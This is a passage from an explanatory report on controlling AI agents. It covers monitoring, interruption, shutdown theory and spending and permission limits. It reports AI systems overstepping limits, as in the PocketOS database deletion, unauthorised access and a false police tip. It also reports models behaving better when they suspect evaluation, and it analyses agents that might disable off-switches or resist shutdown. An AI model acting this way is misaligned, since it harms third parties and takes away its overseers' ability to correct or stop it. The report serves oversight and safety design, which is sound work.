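Raising the catch rate barely helps, because a monitor that caught every harmful action would still produce 510 alarms, only 10 of them real. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the false alarm rate *f* fell from 0.5% to 0.05%, there would be 59 alarms, 9 of them real, and the supervisors could review them in three hours.

Harm as rare as 10 in 100,000 is realistic. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of a report on Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, states that the company's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in under 0.01% of completions, or fewer than 10 in 100,000. A completion is one stretch of text from the model, so the units differ somewhat, and the monitoring may have missed some cases.

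The assumed false alarm rate may be too pessimistic. Anthropic's software blocked only about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions, so it can't have wrongly blocked more than that. At this rate the firm would get about two false alarms a day. But a monitor that flags so little may miss more harmful actions, and companies usually want to be more certain before blocking an action than before flagging one.

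The people who review the alarms will also miss some harm, because someone who sees 56 false alarms for every real one has good reason to expect the next to be false. If reviewers recognised real alarms as rarely as Anthropic's testers recognised dangerous commands (13.6%), they would act on about one of the nine real ones.

### Sampling and ranking

The supervisors could save time by reviewing only some of the alarms. Suppose three of the nine real alarms concern payments that would lose the firm $20,000 each, and the other six concern payments that would lose it $500 each, for a total of $63,000. The last row of the table assumes that the alarms for all three large payments are among the 102 with the most money at stake.

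| Alarms reviewed | Hours | Real alarms found | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 509 | 25.4 | 9 | $63,000 |
| 102 at random | 5.1 | About 2 | About $12,600 |
| The 102 with the most at stake | 5.1 | At least 3 | At least $60,000 |

Reviewing a random fifth of the payments saves four fifths of the time but loses four fifths of the benefit. Reviewing the fifth with the highest estimated severity saves as much time and keeps nearly all of the benefit, because a few payments cause most of the loss. But this ranking depends on a good estimate of severity. A $500 payment ranks low even if it is the first of forty to the same fraudster, so the supervisors should probably also review a random sample of lower-ranked payments.

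They could also sample actions that the monitor did not flag, to learn what it misses. This works for frequent faults. If the agents make an unflagged error in 2% of payments, a random sample of 200 payments has a 98% chance of containing at least one.

Random sampling is a very poor way to find rare harm. Each day the monitor leaves 99,491 actions unflagged, one of which is harmful. A supervisor who checked 200 of them every day would need about 500 days on average to find a harmful one. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged actions are harmful, supervisors would have to check about 30,000 and find no harm, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each.

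Another option is to run a second automated check on everything the first one flags. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, the supervisors would get about 33 alarms a day, 8 of them real, and could review them in under two hours. The calculation assumes that the second check doesn't tend to miss the same things as the first, which is doubtful if both use similar models.

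### Slow detection

Anthropic used two stages of this kind when it searched its own records in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the open internet.

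Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan left out some transcripts it should have included, which the company came across in August while gathering material for METR. These contained the fourth case, which dated from January and had gone undetected for about seven months. This is the kind of coverage failure that monika_j and Hobbhahn want evaluators to check for first.

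The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At three minutes each, the review would have taken one person about 230 working years. The search found the same four cases and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring, though the result depends on how well the first scan picked out the relevant transcripts and how well Claude judged them.

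A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious behaviour on real websites. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal impact, and notified each agency.

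Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

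The authorities called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The notice came 81 days after the tip. Little harm resulted, but only because the tip ended up as spam. If it had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on a false lead. An identifier on the form might have shown the site's operators at once that an AI agent had filled it in.

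If a similar delay let an agent send one bad $500 payment a day for 81 days, the firm could lose $40,500. It would also need records covering all 81 days, which it would not have if it kept them for only 72 hours.

### Why monitoring alone gives no leverage

Monitoring helps with only one of the four tests of a lever, which is knowing when to use it. A supervisor who is alerted to a problem still can't stop the agents if the suspend command doesn't reach them.

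*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to its findings by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Detection gave the company a reason to act, but it was the cut that changed what its agents could do.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, puts more weight on detection. She argues that it hasn't kept pace with what AI can do, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see. The second claim is a little too strong, since a bank's daily spending limit holds whether or not anyone is watching. But a limit covers only what somebody anticipated. People have to detect any other problem before they can intervene, so Verma is right about most of what could go wrong.

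A monitor becomes much more useful when it can trigger an intervention automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, which checks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, without waiting for a person to respond. It also ends the task and alerts a person.

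The firm could do the same with its payments and other actions, but every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work. Each day, its monitor would stop the 9 harmful actions and 500 harmless ones. If the 9 would have cost $63,000, automatic blocking is worthwhile as long as a wrongly blocked action costs less than $126 on average. A short delay to a routine payment probably costs less than that. A blocked repair to a failing database could cost far more, so the firm might block flagged payments automatically and send flagged repairs to a person.

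### Does being watched change behaviour?

Monitoring may itself be a means of control, because people behave better when they know that someone is watching, and agents may too. Some evidence supports this. Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news, reported Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or under evaluation. The model generally complied more with safety expectations when its reasoning suggested that it was under scrutiny, an effect Anthropic called "moderate".

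If agents at work react in the same way, a firm could get some benefit just by telling them, truthfully, that a monitor checks every action. But this only pushes an agent towards what it thinks the watcher wants. If management wants small suppliers paid in 10 days instead of 30, someone has to change the agents' instructions, because closer monitoring won't make that happen.

The effect also makes the evidence from monitoring harder to trust. If an agent complies more when it suspects scrutiny, the record of those sessions will look better than its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic didn't think this had kept it from learning about important problems in Opus 4.6, partly because it also studied the model's behaviour in real use and its internal workings. A firm that rents its agents can rarely study their internal workings.

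Monitoring employees works largely because somebody can act on what they see. A clerk who learns that nobody looks at the camera footage has little reason to worry about the camera. The nearest equivalent for agents is to retrain them or take away their permissions. Anthropic told reporters it was modifying Claude's training to make such misbehaviour less likely, but the five supervisors at the firm cannot do this.

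The evidence is also thin, because it concerns how one model behaved when it suspected it was being tested, which is different from being routinely monitored at work. The agent that sent the Philadelphia tip did so even though it was working for its own developer, which probably monitors agents more closely than most firms do.

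## Interruption

When an alarm is real, the usual first response is to stop the agent and then investigate. The stop may be permanent or last only a few minutes. Either way, it has several parts, and a weakness in one can make the rest useless.

### The parts of a stop

Suppose one of the firm's purchasing agents keeps ordering the wrong pump, and a supervisor wants it to stop.

The supervisor needs a *signal* that the agent system receives and recognises as genuine. If any text the agent reads can stop it, a prankster could halt the firm's purchasing with one line in a price list. But if the agent treats such lines as tricks, it may ignore the supervisor too. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) planted fake stop requests in data that seven AI models read while working, and one model stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests it received. In their main tests, the agent could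 check a digital signature on the request, so it didn't have to guess whether the request was genuine.

Somebody also needs the *authority to decide*. A supervisor who may pause payments on her own can act within a minute, but if she has to consult the finance director first, the payments continue until she reaches him or her.

The *mechanism* is whatever ends the agent's activity. Asking the model to stop works only if it complies, but making the harness stop calling the model works whether or not it complies. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of shutdown, separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself for a similar reason.

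That work also counts a system as shut down only if any subagents have shut down too, which concerns the *reach* of an interruption. Scheduled tasks, like subagents, can keep running after the agent stops. If the purchasing agent has set up an order that repeats every Monday, the supervisor can stop the agent on Friday and still receive more pumps the following week.

Stopping an agent should leave it and the systems it is working on in a *safe state*. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave records split between the old system and the new one. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), treat an interruption as a temporary switch to different behaviour, which need not mean standing still. A robot at the edge of a cliff, for example, should step back. The software equivalent might be to finish or reverse the current transaction and record what remains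 to be done.

Finally, someone has to undo what the agent did before it stopped, since stopping it does not send back pumps that have already arrived. The supervisor needs a list of the wrong orders, a way to cancel them, and suppliers who will accept the cancellations.

### Faster than the harm

A stop prevents a harm only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until the harm

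Suppose the agents that pay the firm's European suppliers start sending money to the wrong accounts, at €2,000 a minute. A supervisor notices after 20 minutes. She spends 12 minutes confirming the error and getting permission to act, and stopping the agents takes another 3. The firm loses €70,000 in those 35 minutes, but would have lost €4,000 if an automatic rule had halted the payments after two minutes.

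When losses build up steadily like this, "time until the harm" means the time until the loss exceeds what the firm can accept. If the firm can accept €10,000, it has five minutes for all three steps together. People will rarely be that quick, especially if they have other alarms to handle. If 50 alarms are already waiting and each of the five supervisors clears one every three minutes, a new alarm waits half an hour before anyone looks at it.

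Splitting up the time also helps the firm decide what to improve. A perfect stop button would save at most 3 of the 35 minutes, or €6,000. Letting the supervisor pause payments first and confirm the error afterwards would save 12 minutes, or €24,000. This works if a pause does little harm and is easy to reverse, and payments to suppliers can usually wait an hour.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

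Financial firms encountered this problem before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012 an automated order router at the American broker Knight Capital malfunctioned, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US securities regulator, the SEC, described the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. When Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a technician missed one, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't test the function again. When the new programme started, the eighth server therefore kept sending smaller orders even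 after a customer's order was complete.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. The loss averaged more than $10 million a minute.

The first signs were 97 emails that an internal system sent staff from about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and named an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. But their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

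Knight saw that something was wrong almost as soon as the losses began, but spent most of the 45 minutes finding the cause and stopping the orders. The firm had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC found that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to make the same error.

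Knight even had a suitable limit, a $2 million cap on the account where the positions were building up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate that morning, the positions passed $2 million in about a second, too fast for any human to react but not for an automatic block. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

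After the orders stopped, Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions to get rid of, and it couldn't undo the effect on other traders. In 37 stocks, the price had moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half of the trades.

The router followed fixed code, which made it much simpler than an AI agent, and it traded faster than most agents act. It did not resist being stopped, so the case is good evidence that a firm can fail to stop a passive machine, but it provides little evidence about machines that might interfere with the attempt.

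### An alert that didn't lead to a stop

At Knight the decision took minutes, but it can take weeks. In the hacking spree that went unnoticed at OpenAI in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal team had first observed warning signs in late May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided to let the evaluation run, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

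CyberScoop reports that OpenAI took one affected service offline after 4 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The breach peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI began revoking the affected credentials on 19 July (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*), 22 days after the alert.

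OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". The qualification is fair, because most alarms are false and the staff in June couldn't know that this one mattered. But few things are easier for a company to pause than a research evaluation. A standing rule to pause any evaluation until somebody has explained the alert would have caused OpenAI little disruption and might have prevented the breach.

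### The off-switch game

An agent could also influence whether anyone stops it, for example by disabling the switch or by acting before anyone can object. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would have an incentive to leave the switch alone. They describe a game between a human and a robot that has a particular action in mind. The robot can do one of three things:

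- act at once, without giving the human a chance to object;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, by announcing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or presses the switch.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. It doesn't know whether the action is good or bad for her, but she does.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The average value of acting at once is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the good actions and blocks the bad ones, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by deferring because her decision gives it information it lacked.

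Now suppose the human blocks only 13.6% of bad actions, the rate among the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and wrongly stops 10% of good ones. The good actions then contribute 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 and the bad ones −0.4 × 0.864 × 10 = −3.46, so deferring is worth 1.94.

| The robot's choice | Average if the action is good | Average if the action is bad | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
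| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to the error-prone human | 9 | −8.64 | 1.94 |

The robot does slightly better not to defer. Since its goal is to benefit the human, she does slightly better too.

This result depends on how often the human wrongly stops good actions. If the human blocks a share *b* of bad actions and a share *g* of good ones, deferring beats acting at once when 4*b* > 6*g*. With *b* at 13.6%, deferring is better as long as *g* is below about 9%. Anthropic's experiment didn't measure *g*, but Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, which suggests that it may be nearer 3%. Deferring would then be worth 2.36, so even a very inattentive human could be worth consulting.

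Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version. Let *U* be the action's value to the human and π(*U*) the probability that she allows it. The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the robot's best alternative. If the human never errs, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. If the human presses the switch at random, like a lightning strike, deferring can't beat the best alternative.

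For an error-prone human, they get a more detailed result by assuming that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is unsure and she is discerning, and less when it is confident and she often overrules it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

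Whether a robot should defer to a human depends heavily on how confident it is that its action is good. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 9. Deferring to a careful human who blocks 89% of bad actions but wrongly stops 10% of good ones is worth only 8.50. As agents get better at their jobs, deferring to the same supervisor becomes less worthwhile. Sometimes an agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

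A designer can strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it less certain about what the human wants, but a robot that is too uncertain isn't much use. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### When the agent's values are wrong

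The off-switch game relies on the agent having a roughly correct idea of what people might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people need an off switch most when this isn't so. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the off-switch game, in which an agent learns a person's goals by interacting with them.)

In Carey's example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is always worth 1. The human knows which case applies and can advise the agent. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent values the action at +54 in the second case. The faulty agent then believes the action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the action whatever the human advises. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases (0.1 × 0.5), an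 average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The other cases are worth at most 2 to her, which is too little to make up for this loss, so she would be better off without the agent.

Letting the human order a shutdown before the damage occurs doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects no benefit from obeying. The agent is still uncertain, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, but it is considering the wrong possibilities.

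A hard-coded stop works better. If the software carries out a shutdown order whatever the agent calculates, the human can request the safe alternative and order a shutdown if the agent does something else. Her payoff is 1 in the 90% of cases where the agent is sound and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the agent can avoid the point where the order takes effect, she again faces an expected loss.

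Carey also tries rewarding the agent for accepting a shutdown. If the reward is large, even a sound agent shuts down, and the human gains nothing. If the reward exactly replaces what the agent loses by shutting down, the agent has no reason to avoid the button or to preserve it, so it will remove the button if it can gain even slightly by using the hardware for something else.

The 10% error rate is invented, and with a much smaller one the human would be better off on average. But the faulty agent would still ignore her, and a stop is meant for cases in which other precautions have failed. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers have verified than on everything the agent believes about human values. For the firm, this favours building the stop into the harness over asking the model to stop, if the agent can't change the harness.

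### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns from rewards can come to avoid interruptions even if its goals are correct. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is more important. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If this happens on half the trips, a trip earns only 0.5 on average. The robot then learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

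Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption by its trigger, the behaviour that replaces the agent's own, and the probability θ that the replacement takes effect once the trigger occurs. Roughly, they call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually chooses as it would if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

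Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of learning by trial and error. Both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, both methods move the estimate for the last action part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)
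- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next.

Suppose going outside earns no immediate reward, carrying a box once outside is worth 10, being shut down there is worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The Q-learning target for going outside is 0.9 × 10 = 9, even if somebody then shuts the robot down. The Sarsa target is 9 when the robot carries a box and 0 when somebody shuts it down, so if interruptions happen half the time, the estimate settles around 4.5. If staying indoors is worth 6, the Q-learning robot keeps going out, while the Sarsa robot stays in.

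Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change: after an interruption, it calculates the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classifies Q-learning's solution as a kind of ignorance, since the agent behaves as if it will always be free to act optimally later.

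The guarantee requires that stops sometimes fail, because an agent that people always interrupt in some situation never learns what would have happened there. θ, the probability that a stop works, therefore has to start below 1 and rise towards it. In one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong allow, θ is 90% after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000. Few firms would accept a 10% failure rate while the agent is still inexperienced, but they could avoid it by letting the agent learn in a simulation first.

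The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite environment that the agent can explore endlessly. Orseau and Armstrong prove a similar result for an idealised agent in a much larger class of environments, but no computer could run that agent. They leave open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way, and name policy search as a doubtful case. Developers mostly train language models with methods of that type. Scheduled interruptions are also left as an open problem. An agent that knows the firm will pause it every night at 2 a.m. should finish its transactions beforehand, but a safely interruptible agent acts as if the pause will never come.

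### The shutdown theorems

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions. But an agent that can plan might work out that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, even if nobody has ever interrupted it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about such agents. "Prefers" and "believes" here describe how an agent acts and imply nothing about what it feels.

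An agent with a shutdown button can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. According to the First Theorem, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the button to be pressed will try to get it pressed.

Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 4, and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent does nothing. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7. Interfering to reduce the chance to 10% is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. Thornley's proof works without numerical values like these. It relies mostly on ordinary consistency conditions, such as that an agent which prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. It also uses a more distinctive condition, that the agent cares only about what follows from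 tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference about the button's position. The Second Theorem suggests that such indifference is hard to combine with usefulness, because an agent that distinguishes outcomes finely enough to do a job well will often prefer one position to the other.

According to the Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. In the example, interfering is worth 2.4. If the press would come ten steps from now, an agent that discounts each step by 1% would give up as much as 2.17 now to interfere, while one that discounts each step by half would give up only about 0.002. The firm wants patient agents for long tasks such as keeping parts in stock for a year, so it can't easily avoid the problem by making them short-sighted.

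The theorems show that an agent that reliably doesn't resist shutdown must violate at least one of their conditions. They don't show that any existing agent resists shutdown. Thornley proposes checking which conditions a useful agent could safely violate, but a first look found no clear candidate. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a related impossibility result for agents that maximise expected reward while seeing only part of their environment.

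One approach that grew out of Thornley's work is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Such an agent could prefer one way of spending the next hour to another, but wouldn't prefer running for two hours to running for one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that Cullen and colleagues nearly achieved this in small grid worlds where agents collect coins. He objects that it makes agents less useful, because they pick a longer run only about as often as a shorter one even when the longer run would let them collect many more coins. A firm might accept this for an agent with access to its bank account but not for one that sorts email.

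Thorstad's main criticism is that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat the disgusting thing it has picked up, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying them. Thornley's condition about tampering then fails.

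This is a good reply for agents whose values are roughly right, but Carey's faulty agent would ignore the request. Thorstad is also mainly concerned with requests that would avert an existential catastrophe. A request to pause orders for pumps carries much less information than an emphatic warning of that kind, so an agent could more easily conclude that the firm really wants the order finished.

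In recent tests, models obeyed most requests to stop, but none of the seven that Biyani and colleagues examined obeyed in every scenario. Even a small failure rate matters when a firm has many agents. If 1% of requests fail and a supervisor asks 200 agents to stop, about two will carry on. She can stop those two through the harness if she knows which ones they are.

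## Limits on money, computing power and permissions

An agent that ignores a request to stop still can't spend more than its bank allows. Someone sets this kind of limit before the agent starts. Another system, such as the bank's, enforces it while the agent runs, so nobody has to be watching.

### Kinds of limit

| Limit | What it bounds | Example at the firm with 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Money paid out | The bank refuses payments beyond €1,000 a day per agent |
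| Computing quota | Processors, storage, helper agents | An agent may start at most two helpers |
| Time limit | Length of a run | The harness ends every run after four hours |
| Rate limit | Actions per minute or hour | The database accepts ten deletions a minute |
| Narrow, expiring credential | Which systems an agent can reach, what it can do there, and until when | A key reads one supplier's invoices and stops working after an hour |
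| Separate right for irreversible acts | Changes that nobody can undo | Deleting a backup takes a second key, which a supervisor holds |

Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommend several of these limits in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Like Bengio and colleagues, they want an agent's credentials to expire, and they also want the agent to obtain a new credential for each high-impact action. Expiry helps because people forget to revoke credentials. If a forgotten key lasts an hour rather than a year, an agent has much less time to come across it while it still works. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, adds that people shouldn't be able to give an agent rights they lack themselves.

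One of the agencies' scenarios shows why irreversible actions need a separate permission. An agent that installs security patches has broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. If deleting logs required a separate permission, the agent could still install the patch but not delete the logs. The agencies want designers or operators to decide which actions need a person's approval, whereas under Schulman's proposal the agent decides when to ask.

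### Checking the limit before the money goes out

A limit works only if something checks it before each payment, as the unconnected $2 million cap at Knight Capital showed.

Claude Code has an option that caps what an unattended run may spend on calls to the model. The documentation, quoted in LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short*, describes the cap as the maximum amount to spend "before stopping". In *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, Ozmen set it to $0.05, asked for a 5,000-word essay and was billed $0.152. Ozmen explains that the program checks the total only between turns, so a run can exceed the cap by the cost of one turn. This is one blogger's test and the overrun was ten cents, but if a payment system checked its total only between payments, the last payment could be of any size.

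Agents that share an allowance can also overspend it together. Suppose €1,000 is left and 20 agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees enough for a €1,000 payment and makes one, so they pay out €20,000 in total. To prevent this, the payment system has to reserve the money for one payment before it answers the next agent.

### A cap for each agent and a cap for the fleet

Suppose each of the firm's 200 agents may spend up to €1,000 a day. One faulty agent can then lose at most €1,000 a day. But copies of the same model tend to share faults, and if all 200 go wrong together, they can lose €200,000 in a day while each stays within its cap. The firm therefore also needs a cap on the agents' total daily spending.

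The fleet cap can be far below €200,000, because the agents rarely all need their full allowances on the same day. Suppose each agent spends €1,000 on one day in 20 and €50 on the others. The fleet then spends about €19,500 on an average day. If the agents' busy days are independent, a €30,000 cap would interrupt legitimate work only about once in 2,000 days, when at least 22 agents are busy at once. If suppliers all send their bills at the end of the month, though, the busy days coincide and the firm needs a higher cap on those days.

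| Caps in place | Most that one faulty agent can lose in a day | Most that 200 faulty agents can lose in a day |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 per agent | €1,000 | €200,000 |
| €30,000 for the fleet | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Both | €1,000 | €30,000 |

With only the fleet cap, one broken agent could use up the whole allowance and leave the other 199 unable to pay anyone.

Even with both caps, losses can build up from day to day. The fleet cap also has to be higher than ordinary spending, so the agents could send their usual €19,500 to the wrong accounts without reaching it. A list of approved bank accounts would protect the firm against this better than a lower cap would.

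### Harms that cost nothing to cause

A spending cap works well when money is the main thing at risk, but an agent can do other kinds of damage while spending almost nothing. Gardhouse and colleagues call the losses from Anthropic's vending business trivial, and they were small largely because the business had little to lose.

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. No plausible spending cap would have prevented this, but a limit of ten deletions a minute would have kept the loss to about 17 files in that time.

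Anthropic describes three actions that its automated check blocked inside the company. A spending cap would not have stopped any of them. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. In another, it tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full administrative control. Agents that can grant permissions can undo the firm's other limits, so the cybersecurity agencies want to prohibit agents from changing their own permissions.

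Some of the damage falls on people who never agreed to use an agent. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this.

Leaked secrets are the hardest case. A rate limit hardly helps, because an agent can give away a password in one message, and the firm can't take it back. The firm has to keep the agent from reading the secret or from sending anything outside the firm.

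### PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account of what happened:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing.
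2. It found that a credential didn't match, and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a token, a key that lets programs give Railway commands, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send a single delete command. The volume held the live data, and Railway's system deleted it without asking for confirmation.
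5. The volume also held its own backups, which disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane was at his computer and saw it happen, but only began to understand it when texts arrived about systems going down. He was a human on the loop at PocketOS, but he had no chance to intervene.

On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Both companies told Leib that Railway later recovered the data (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

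The clearest missing limit was a narrow credential. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, and the two companies disagree about why it didn't have one. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token, so each one had full power over everything. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit tokens to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab describes concern where a token works, and he doesn't say that they restrict what it can do there. A token for managing domains in the live environment might therefore still have been able to delete the live database.

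It also lacked a separate safeguard for irreversible acts. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by a program took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and was told by an employee in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, that deletion by a program was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions by programs, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

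The undo window seems the more valuable of the two limits. It would have saved the data even though the token was too broad, and it requires only two more days of storage.

The agent's instructions at PocketOS prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but this rule did not stop the agent. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That response is poor evidence of why it acted, since a model will produce a plausible explanation on request. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing", and IMDA similarly advises organisations to block an agent's access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

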